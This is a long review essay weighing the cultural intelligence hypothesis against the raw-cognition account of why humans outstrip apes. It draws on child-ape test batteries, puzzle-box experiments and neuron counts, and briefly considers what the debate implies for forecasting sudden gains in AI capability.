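# The cultural intelligence hypothesis and sudden gains in AI capability

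## Two explanations of the gap between humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some six or seven million years ago. Humans have since taken up farming, built cities and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees still live by foraging in equatorial Africa. The human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Researchers have two main explanations for this gap in ability. The *raw-cognition account* is that humans outperform other apes mainly because each human brain is better at thinking in general. The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is that they do so mainly because they have special skills for learning from and with others, which let knowledge build up over generations.

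Estimates of the date of the split vary with the method. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Great ape Y Chromosome and mitochondrial DNA phylogenies reflect subspecies structure* uses mutations on the Y chromosome to estimate 6.9 million years. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information* gives an age of about seven million years for *Sahelanthropus*, one of the earliest fossils that researchers assign to the human line. All of these are short spans for evolution, and the brain grew during only part of them. *What Makes Humans Smart?*, a Harvard Magazine profile of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work, dates the brain's threefold expansion to the last two million years. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) gives a looser date of the last few million years.

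The difference between humans' and chimpanzees' effects on the world is harder to put into one number. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reports that chimpanzees have about 20 types of tool and may use up to five to reach a single goal. Humans control vast flows of energy and matter, and their population size and range don't fit the usual pattern for vertebrates. They also spread quickly. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and lived in almost every land habitat outside Antarctica by 5,000 years ago. Local genetic change explains rather little of this spread.

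Laland and Seed reviewed abilities that might separate humans from other animals, including planning for the future, tool use, problem solving, social understanding and communication, and found that no single one explains the gap. Other animals have each of these to some degree. That leaves differences of degree, or combinations of them, and the two accounts disagree about which differences produced the gap.

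### Better brains or better learning from others

Cantlon and Piantadosi give a full recent statement of the raw-cognition account in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They propose that genetic change raised one general capacity, the amount of information a brain can store and pass between its systems per unit of time. Memory, attention and learning all draw on that capacity, so they improved together. They suggest this happened because the human fetus makes cortical neurons for longer than other primate fetuses do, which probably packs the cortex more densely. The account doesn't require a new innate faculty for language or for understanding other minds.

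Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to show how a modest increase in memory could turn a learner that only memorises into one that finds rules, an ability that looks new in kind. Suppose the learner sees the string of letters *abbabbabb*. If it can hold all nine letters in memory, it can find a shorter description, "repeat *abb* three times", and use that rule to continue the string. If it can hold only three letters, no rule is shorter than the letters themselves, so it can only memorise them. In the model, such rules begin to appear once memory exceeds four or five items. The learner is idealised, so the result shows that a threshold of this kind is possible but leaves open whether human ancestors crossed one.

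Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold a similar, older view. Other animals, they argue, have "dedicated intelligence", which suits particular problems in particular environments. Humans have "improvisational intelligence", which lets them reason about cause and effect in mental models and so devise a trap or a poison to suit wherever they live. These three think that the mind consists largely of special-purpose mechanisms with much innate content, so "across the board" describes their view less well than it describes Cantlon and Piantadosi's. Both groups think that the individual's reasoning drives human success, and that learning from others helps by making information easier to get.

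Boyd and colleagues grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain the gap. Their main example is the Central Inuit of the Arctic, who had to know that caribou skins from the autumn hunt have fur of the right thickness for winter clothing, how to carve a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat without soot, and how to strengthen a short driftwood bow by lashing a web of sinew to its back. People often use such techniques without understanding why they work. Boyd and colleagues argue that nobody could work out all of this knowledge in a lifetime. Each generation learns it from the last, adds a little and passes it on. Knowledge that has built up in this way, until no individual could have invented it alone, is called *cumulative culture*.

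Supporters of both accounts agree that humans reason well and learn a great deal from one another, but they disagree about which ability set the limit. The accounts imply different outcomes for a few hundred human infants who somehow grew up healthy with nobody to learn from. If the raw-cognition account is right, they and their descendants should reinvent a good deal of human technology fairly soon, because they would still have the ability that produced it. If the cultural account is right, they would live more like unusually clever apes for a very long time. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers rely on less direct evidence.

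### Three claims under one name

The cultural label covers at least three separate claims, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and their colleagues (2007) argue in *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* that humans have a set of social skills unique to the species, which appear early in childhood and let a child take part in a cultural group and exchange knowledge with it. They supported this with a battery of tests on toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans. On this view, a two-year-old need not be better than an ape at handling the physical world, because the child's advantage is in learning from other people, and its other advantages develop over years of doing so.

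Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart offer an evolutionary explanation that covers any species that learns socially. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) argue that because brain tissue consumes a lot of energy and slows an animal's development, a bigger brain spreads only if the skills it yields outweigh these disadvantages. An animal that learns alone may never discover a skill that its brain would allow it to master, since discovery is partly luck. An animal that can watch its mother or its neighbours acquires the skill more reliably. The same extra brain tissue is therefore more useful in a species that learns socially, and natural selection can favour it sooner. On this account, such species evolve to learn better in general, including when an animal learns on its own.

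The evidence for this comes from comparisons between species. Burkart and colleagues report that, among birds and primates, rates of innovation rise with brain size and with the efficiency of social learning. Such correlations cannot show which came first. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) makes a narrower comparison, between Sumatran and Bornean orangutans. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild, so they should have experienced stronger selection for learning. In zoos, where both species live under similar conditions, the Sumatrans solved problems better, showed more self-restraint and explored more cautiously. The claim predicts this result, but with only two species, some other difference in their histories could have produced it.

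Andrew Whiten, a psychologist who helped to develop this version, sees a puzzle in it. An animal that copies a skill usually doesn't have to work it out for itself. Some West African chimpanzees crack nuts, and experiments show that chimpanzees who have never done it can learn by watching. If most wild nut-crackers learn this way, there is little selection for the intelligence needed to invent the skill. Burkart and colleagues point out that a copied skill still takes practice, but Whiten, in a commentary printed with their article, objects that practice is rather far from reasoning and flexibility. He accepts that imitating well and storing a large repertoire may require a bigger brain. Social learning may therefore select for larger brains without doing much for reasoning in particular, and this looks like the weakest part of the argument.

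Whiten also objects that Burkart and colleagues conflate their claim with Tomasello's, which concerns only humans. Tomasello's claim once had its own name, the "Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis", after Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who held that children's thinking develops through their interactions with other people.

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna call a connected population that stores and recombines knowledge a *collective brain*. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares people to neurons, because an invention doesn't depend on a particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. New ideas come mostly from small improvements, lucky accidents and new combinations of old ideas. Innovation therefore depends on how well people are connected, how accurately they pass things on and how varied their ideas are. Two populations of equally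 clever people could differ enormously in what they can do, and testing a single child or ape would not reveal the difference.

If van Schaik and Burkart are right, the cultural and raw-cognition explanations are partly compatible. Humans would be better individual thinkers, as the raw-cognition account holds, because their ancestors learned from one another. A test in which humans beat apes at solitary puzzles would then be hard to explain on Herrmann and Tomasello's account but would fit van Schaik and Burkart's. Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated a similar feedback loop, in which accumulated knowledge favours brains that can hold it, and larger brains that learn well from others accumulate more knowledge. In their simulation, the loop runs away, as it seems to have done in humans, only under narrow conditions.

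Social learning also depends on individual cognition, since it needs individuals who know something worth copying. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, social learning reliably emerged only among agents of intermediate capacity. Weaker agents produced no cues reliable enough to use, and stronger ones had little need of them. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, found that simulated populations did best on hard tasks when their members were highly intelligent but rarely innovated, and mostly recombined what was already known. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who favor the raw-cognition explanation, describe their theory as a good fit with versions of the cultural explanation that include an evolutionary expansion of learning and memory.

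The remaining questions are how much of what humans can do today depends on the individual brain, how much depends on the knowledge accumulated around it, and which had to change first for the other to grow.

### Why AI forecasters care

If a small change to an ape's brain was enough to produce the gap, then a small change to an AI system might also produce a jump in what it can do, with little warning from earlier systems. Some forecasters rest much of their case for sudden progress on this comparison, while others think it is weak. If better individual thinking produced the human gap, the place to look for the source of a jump in AI is the model itself. If cumulative culture did, a jump could come from better ways for AI systems to pass on what they have learned, even if no single system becomes more intelligent. *The evolution of general intelligence in all animals and machines* (Holekamp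 and Miikkulainen, 2017) finds the cultural intelligence hypothesis of limited use, and says that a viable theory of how general intelligence evolved should also predict the conditions under which people can build machines that have it.

A *sudden gain* is a rise in capability well above what the earlier trend predicted for the same period. For example, if scores on a test have been rising by ten points a year, a thirty-point rise in one year is a sudden gain, but another ten-point rise is not, even if scores are already high.

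*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe its speed. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a measurable test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At a more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes over two decades. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful ones arrive. Other forecasters object to the test because an AI could become dangerous well before its abilities affect economic statistics. A takeoff that is slow by this test could also include sudden gains on particular tasks.

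Gains in AI capability can come from several sources, and the comparison with humans requires distinguishing three of them. An AI model that sorts out household accounts can illustrate each one. *Model scale* is the size of the model and the computation and data used to train it. A larger model trained on more text adds up a long column correctly where the old one made mistakes. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, step-by-step routines or other agents to work with. When someone connects the old model to a spreadsheet and tells it to check each total, it gets the column right too, although its *weights*, the numbers inside the trained model, haven't changed. A *shared knowledge store* holds notes, code, skills or proofs that one AI agent writes and others can reuse. One agent eventually works out that a certain bank's files put the month before the day,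 and writes this down. The next agent, working for another customer of the same bank, reads the note and doesn't have to work it out again.

Model scale is the closest parallel to a larger brain, and a shared knowledge store is the closest to cumulative culture. Scaffolding doesn't fit neatly with either. A spreadsheet helps a model working alone much as a stick helps a lone ape, but software that connects many agents also lets them learn from one another.

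## Tests that compare children with apes

A two-year-old child has absorbed only a little of her culture. She can't read, has never been to school and has been talking for about a year. The raw-cognition account implies that she is already ahead of an ape on most kinds of problem, while the cultural intelligence hypothesis implies an early lead mainly on social problems. Comparing young children with apes is therefore a practical, if imperfect, substitute for the impossible experiment of raising infants with nobody to learn from.

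### The 2007 test battery

Herrmann and colleagues made this comparison in 2007 with the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks mostly taken from earlier primate studies. They gave it to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. None of the children or apes had seen the tasks before, and each took three to five hours, spread over several days, to finish them.

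Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. Some tested spatial reasoning, such as keeping track of a reward after it was moved. Others tested understanding of quantity, such as telling which of two amounts was larger. The rest tested understanding of cause and effect, such as using a noise to work out where a reward was. The other six tasks were social. In the social-learning task, a tester showed how to solve a simple but not obvious problem and then let the participant try. The communication tasks included finding a hidden reward by following a tester's cues. Two tasks tested *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others see, want or know. In one, an adult tried and failed to do something, and the participant had to work out what the adult had intended.

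Children and chimpanzees had the same average score on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
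| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that better memory, faster learning or sharper perception would have raised the children's scores in both domains by a similar amount. Since the children scored higher than the apes in only one, they took the result as strong support for their hypothesis. They suggest that a toddler's physical reasoning is still roughly that of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

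Children and chimpanzees had similar average scores on the physical tasks, but their physical skills may still differ. Children did better on three of the four causality tasks, averaging about 80 percent against the chimpanzees' 63. The fourth task was a single trial in which participants had to use a stick to pull in an out-of-reach reward. Only 23 percent of the children succeeded, compared with 74 percent of the chimpanzees, which was enough to make the two groups' overall causality scores about equal. A participant who guessed could also be right some of the time on nine of the ten physical tasks, but on only two of the six social ones, so a real difference in physical skill would look smaller than an equal difference in social skill.

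Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the children's lead in causality allows another reading. Humans may differ from other apes in having a broad ability to reason about causes they cannot see, such as other people's thoughts. They think it plausible that this ability evolved for understanding minds and only later extended to objects, but the battery does not test which came first. If reasoning about objects came first, the result would better fit the view of Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides that causal reasoning is central to human success.

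The children's lead on social tasks is uneven too. Children and apes did equally well at gesturing to a tester to get a hidden reward. The biggest difference by far was in social learning, and without that scale the gap between children and chimpanzees in the social domain would shrink from 38 points to about 20. This fits the cultural hypothesis, which depends most on humans being good at learning from others. But the social learning scale had three trials per participant, so a large part of the result rests on those few trials.

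Herrmann and colleagues point out that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. They see this as relevant because dogs have, in a sense, been selected for life in human cultures. Yet dogs have no technology of their own, so skill at reading human cues isn't enough for cumulative culture.

In a later analysis of the battery, *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010) tested whether the same individuals tended to do well at everything. It applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tasks on which the same individuals score high or low together, to the results of 106 chimpanzees and 105 children on 15 tasks. Neither species had a single factor behind all the tasks, as one general ability would have produced. Both had a separate factor for spatial problems. Chimpanzees had one other factor, while the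 children had two, one for physical problems and one for social ones.

If humans have a distinct set of social skills, one would expect the separate social factor found in children. But factor analysis describes how individuals of one species differ from each other, and the difference between species may have another cause. Similarly, two models of car may differ mainly in engine size, while cars of the same model differ mainly in tyre wear. Comparing children with each other wouldn't reveal a general improvement that every human shares.

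The most recent work on apes makes the comparison on social tasks harder to interpret. Bohn and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in ten sessions over a year and a half, and published the results in April 2026 as *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*. Stable differences between individual apes predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group membership did. Using data from other tasks the same apes had done, the researchers also found that scores on nonsocial tasks correlated with one another, which is consistent with a shared underlying ability. Scores on social tasks did not correlate with one another or with anything else. Social cognition in apes may therefore consist of several unrelated skills, in which case a low average score on social tasks would not show that apes lack a single social faculty.

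It is similarly hard to know which abilities tests of self-control and attention measure. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children* (2022), 185 preschoolers and 55 chimpanzees did nine tasks, three each for working memory, inhibition and shifting attention. The correlations between tasks were low to moderate and did not match the three functions that the researchers had hoped to separate.

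### A puzzle box with three stages

Each participant in the 2007 study worked with an adult tester, but knowledge accumulates in groups. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave groups a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door aside released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still and released the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly large and attractive stickers for the children.

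The children were three or four years old and came from nurseries in Scotland. Fifteen of the 35 reached the third stage in two and a half hours per group. Of the 33 chimpanzees in the main experiment, one reached it in 30 hours, and four more reached the second stage. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours, and only two reached the second. Dean and colleagues then trained one female from each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve the whole box and returned her to her group, but her example didn't help the others much.

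The children also behaved quite differently around the box. They gave one another 23 clear instructions, such as telling another child to push a particular button. After seeing an action, they copied it more often than they did something else. Nearly half of them gave away stickers they had won, 215 times in all. No ape or monkey voluntarily handed over food, and the researchers saw no teaching among them. Within the groups of children, those who received help tended to get further. Of the 15 who reached the last stage, nine had been taught, 11 had mostly copied and 11 had been given stickers, and all 15 had at least one of these forms of help. Of the eight who never got started, seven had none.

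Dean and colleagues also checked whether knowledge might fail to build up among animals because thieves take the rewards, high-ranking animals monopolise the box, nobody watches low-ranking inventors, or animals settle for the first solution that works. None of these explanations fitted. For example, the chimpanzees kept trying the buttons and dials after they had solved the first stage, and some poked stalks through the air holes to get at the best food available.

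The link between help and success is a correlation, and it's unclear what each kind of help contributed. Telling a child to push a button gives them useful information. Giving them a sticker might encourage them to keep trying, but it doesn't show them how to use the dial, and a child in a group that has already solved the box will receive more stickers whether or not the stickers help. Dean and colleagues think it improbable that success caused the help or that some third factor caused both, because teaching and giving depend on another child's behaviour and not on the learner's cleverness. Differences between groups could still explain the link, since a child with one capable companion has both a teacher and a source of stickers.

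The original experiment had no children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) added this control in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. They gave the same box to 35 children of about the same age, one at a time, for at most 20 minutes. Nine reached the third and last stage without any teaching, copying or sharing. Children in groups did better on average, mainly because more of them solved at least the first stage (27 of 35, against 16 of 35 working alone). Fifteen children in groups reached the last stage, and the difference from nine was small enough to be due to chance.

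A quarter of the children who worked on the puzzle box alone did in 20 minutes what one chimpanzee in 33 had managed in 30 hours among companions. Teaching and copying during the test can't explain these children's success. Better individual problem solving could explain it, as the raw-cognition account holds, but so could three or four years in homes full of buttons, dials and sliding doors, which are products of human culture. This kind of comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

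Reindl and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion, which depends on how cumulative culture is defined. Some researchers apply the term whenever a skill improves as it passes between individuals. The groups of children met that definition, and perhaps so do the Japanese macaques whose methods of washing food became more efficient over 60 years. Other researchers reserve the term for skills that no individual could invent alone. Solving the box doesn't meet that definition, because nine children did it by themselves. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner raises a related objection about the chimpanzees. She says they can imitate and behave helpfully, and may even teach. Cumulative culture could be extremely rare among them rather than absent.

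### Ages, testers and upbringing

Critics of these experiments say that the children and apes differed in much more than species. Most obviously, the chimpanzees in the 2007 study were ten years old on average, and the children were two and a half.

Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, addressed this objection by comparing 48 children with 49 chimpanzees and bonobos, all aged about two to four. At two, the children were ahead on social tasks and level with the apes on physical ones, as in the 2007 study. By four, the children were well ahead on both, while four-year-old apes did no better than two-year-old apes. The children and apes did equally well on control tasks that measured attention and motivation, so interest in the tests did not explain the gap.

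The testers were also human, which could make a social task easier for a child. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) argue that apes learn socially when the model is a person they have bonded with or a familiar member of their own species, and that in such experiments skills have spread accurately within and between groups. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether a human or another ape played the other part. The children were also shyer than the apes, so nervousness doesn't seem to have put the apes at a disadvantage. Wobber and colleagues add that a human tester would disadvantage apes of every age equally and would matter little on physical tasks, where the children still pulled ahead. But I don't think these points address de Waal's evidence about bonded models, and an unfamiliar tester may well have lowered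 the apes' social-learning scores in particular.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, make the broadest criticism. They list nine well-known comparisons of apes and humans, including the 2007 study, and argue that in every one the groups differed in test setting, preparation, recruitment and procedure as well as in species. The 2007 study's setting was better matched than most, because the children sat behind a Plexiglas window, as some of the apes did. The difference in preparation is more serious, because by the age of two and a half, children have practised following people's pointing and glances every day, and sanctuary apes have had far less practice. In one earlier experiment on pointing, the average ape did worse than the children. The two apes that people had raised in a human cultural setting did about as well as the children, but that is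 a very small sample.

Two more studies provide evidence that upbringing matters. *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) found that apes that had grown up in rich communication with people did better than apes from ordinary captive settings, especially at communication. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports differences in joint attention and cooperation even between two groups of nursery-raised chimpanzees.

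Captivity itself seems to be a smaller problem. Tomasello and Call (2008) reply that there is no evidence that captive apes have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may have more. Many sanctuary apes are orphans, so Wobber and colleagues compared 13 orphans with 13 apes raised by their mothers. The two groups did about equally well on social tasks, where the gap with children is widest, but the mother-reared apes did better on physical tasks.

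If human company improves an ape's social skills, then some of the children's social lead comes from their upbringing rather than an evolved specialisation. That weakens the claim Herrmann and colleagues make about evolution but supports the wider idea that culture shapes thinking. Access to human culture isn't enough, though, without a brain that can make use of it. People have raised several apes at home or taught them to use signs and symbols, including Washoe and Kanzi, and none came close to the abilities of a human adult.

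Unequal preparation can also favour the ape. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, flashed five numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares and had chimpanzees and university students touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu was right on roughly 80 percent of trials and the students on about 40 percent. But Ayumu had practised extensively, unlike the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but it no longer shows that chimpanzees have better memory than humans.

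### Learning what no individual invented

Two experiments in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others a skill they fail to invent on their own. This comes closer to the stricter meaning of cumulative culture than the three-stage box test did.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. Over three months, none of them worked this out. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill in the following months. That is a much better result than Dean and colleagues got with their trained females, perhaps because the task or the time allowed differed.

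In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues found something similar in an animal with a tiny brain. To open a box and reach a sugar reward, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. Colonies with no demonstrator failed to open the box in up to 24 days. Even the demonstrators learned only when the experimenters added a temporary reward for the first step. Five of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned both steps without that extra reward.

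Both results weaken the view that only humans can learn from others what they don't discover for themselves. They are less informative about accumulation, because people devised the solutions and taught them to the first animals, and neither experiment gave the learners a way to improve on them. Failure over a few weeks or months also doesn't prove that no chimpanzee or bee could ever find the solution, although the number of animals and the time they had make it unlikely that the solution is easy to discover.

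If animals can pass on such skills, something else must explain why their traditions stay so modest. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that animal traditions can accumulate improvements but soon reach a limit, whereas human culture can keep producing new possibilities indefinitely. Reindl and colleagues had noted earlier versions of this idea, and for that reason they recommend that experiments use tasks with no best solution. A puzzle box has a last stage, so the experiment can't show what an animal or child who reaches it would have done next.

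Morgan and Feldman connect the difference partly with how individuals think. A person can hold a long sequence of actions in mind, with smaller goals inside larger ones, and other animals may find this hard. Their explanation is therefore only partly cultural. If human culture is open-ended because people can represent more complicated plans, a change in individual cognition may have removed the limit, and social learning then took advantage of it. Their proposal is harder to test than a claim about copying, because no experiment lasts long enough to show that a tradition would never stop growing.

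### From toddlers to adults

Even a fair comparison of toddlers with apes would leave open how adults compare. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is most of the way to maturity, while a child of two and a half has many years of brain development ahead. Someone who holds the raw-cognition account can accept that toddlers and chimpanzees score alike on physical tasks and argue that the human advantage appears later, as the brain develops.

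The way children develop after that age fits both accounts. Wobber and colleagues followed 44 young chimpanzees and bonobos for three years, and the apes improved by an average of about 9 percent on physical tasks and 6 percent on social ones. Children improved by more than 30 percent in both domains between two and four. Even at eight, the oldest age in the ape group, the apes hadn't passed the tests of social learning or of completing an action they had seen someone try and fail to complete. Wobber and colleagues think that early social skills help children learn about everything else, and some of the children's social skills seemed to be prerequisites for others. But they acknowledge that language could be responsible. A brain that learned faster from any kind of experience would also improve in much the same way.

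The battery may also fail to measure the physical abilities that matter most. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons scored largely like apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens. These animals may really be about equal in basic reasoning, or the tasks may be too simple to detect differences that would matter in making a complicated tool or planning a hunt. If the tasks are too simple, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence of how well either can think at their best.

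Researchers test toddlers rather than adults because adults have spent decades learning language, numbers and other people's solutions, and no test can remove the effects of that learning. Wobber and colleagues suggest studying children who lack spoken language, and animals such as dogs and meerkats that cooperate or learn socially but have no language. Such studies could help separate the effects of language from those of other social skills.

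The existing comparisons count against a simple version of the raw-cognition account, in which humans lead apes by a similar margin on every kind of task from early childhood. They support the claim that children are unusually good at learning from others before they are much better than apes at most physical problems. But they cannot show that this early advantage causes the adult gap, because children's brains also go on developing for years, and no comparison so far has separated the effects of the two.

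## Brains, genes and stone tools

Toddlers' test scores provide little information about the adult brain, which is the best physical evidence for the raw-cognition account. Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability, since elephants and several whale species have larger brains than people. Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the number of neurons matters more. She and her colleague Roberto Lent had developed a way to count them by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in small samples and calculating the total.

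The counts showed that rodents and primates pack their neurons differently. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) reports that a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as large, but a primate brain only ten or eleven times as large. A rodent brain scaled up to human size would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, as the primate scaling rule predicts for its size. The same rule gives 28 billion for a chimpanzee. She therefore calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. On her view, humans may think better simply because they have the most neurons of any primate.

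Elephants are an obvious problem for this idea. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, and the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does most planning and reasoning, had only 5.6 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion and the chimpanzee's about eight billion. Collins, Turner and colleagues, in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, support the chimpanzee figure with a direct count of 3.7 billion neurons in half a cortex.

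These numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, questioned whether anyone knows the human total, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the 86 billion figure. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three sets of neuron counts for the human cortex, with averages ranging from 10 to 21 billion. Within each set, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. If that variation is real, two healthy people can differ as much as an average person and a chimpanzee do, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation.

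The human brain also seems to have grown without much change in its organization. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the prefrontal region, often associated with higher thought, holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, adds that the cortex has the same layers in humans as in other great apes, and that researchers have not yet confirmed any neuron type unique to humans. Human neurons do branch more than those of chimpanzees, which gives the cortex trillions of extra connections. These findings fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposal that one general capacity increased. They fit the cultural hypothesis less well, though a larger general-purpose brain would also help humans learn from others.

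### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Several genes found only in the human line affect how many neurons the cortex makes. The best known, *ARHGAP11B*, arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, the new gene gained its effect on brain growth later, through a change to a single letter of DNA. The gene acts on progenitor cells, which divide before birth to produce neurons. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that marmoset fetuses given the gene developed a larger and more folded cortex. Mice given the gene kept their larger cortex into adulthood and showed better cognitive abilities.

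This is the most direct evidence that a tiny genetic change can enlarge a brain and improve thinking. But Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, also had the gene, so it can't explain how living people differ from them. Other genes may also have contributed. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* lists at least five families of duplicated genes that may have helped the frontal cortex expand. One family, *NOTCH2NL*, probably multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas, which didn't evolve human-sized brains.

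*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* questions whether human-specific genes were essential to the expansion. Chimpanzees have nearly five times as many cortical neurons as macaques, an increase that occurred without human-specific genes, and humans have only twice as many as chimpanzees. Lancaster thinks the likely causes are a larger stock of progenitor cells and a longer period in which they make neurons. Many small genetic changes could have produced both, so the expansion could have been sudden or gradual.

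### Species that learn well from others and alone

If more neurons improve thinking, species with larger brains should solve problems better, and among non-human primates they do. Herculano-Houzel cites an analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues (2007) in which absolute brain size predicted a species' cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body. Capuchin monkeys, for example, have large brains for their bodies, but gorillas outperform them.

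Van Schaik and Burkart's argument also predicts that species that learn more from others should be better at learning alone. Reader, Hager and Laland provide the most useful data in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (2011). They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools and extracting hidden food, and added published records of deception. They then corrected for how much researchers had studied each of 62 species.

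Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. The correlation between social learning and innovation was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A single scale accounted for 65 percent of the variation across the five measures. A species' position on that scale also predicted its results in laboratory tests and several measures of its brain size. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the great apes or allowed for similarities between related species.

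These results support the idea that social and individual learning rose together, but they don't favour the cultural explanation over the raw-cognition account, in which a generally better brain would improve both. Reader and colleagues think the two kinds of learning probably share underlying processes, and if they do, selection for one would improve the other regardless of which came first. Innovation is also an indirect measure of individual learning, because researchers can record only what animals happen to do while being watched. *The Ecology of Social Learning in Animals and its Link with Intelligence* favours the cultural hypothesis but says that a direct test needs good estimates of how much social learning occurs in the wild across many species.

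*Orangutan males make increased use of social learning opportunities* compares a sociable population of wild orangutans at Suaq in Sumatra with a less sociable one at Tuanan in Borneo. Young orangutans at Suaq watch others more closely, even after allowing for the extra time they spend in company. They also explore more on their own and end up with more learned skills. Upbringing, genes or both could explain these differences. Sumatran orangutans also did better in the zoo comparison by Forss and colleagues, which suggests that part of the difference is inherited.

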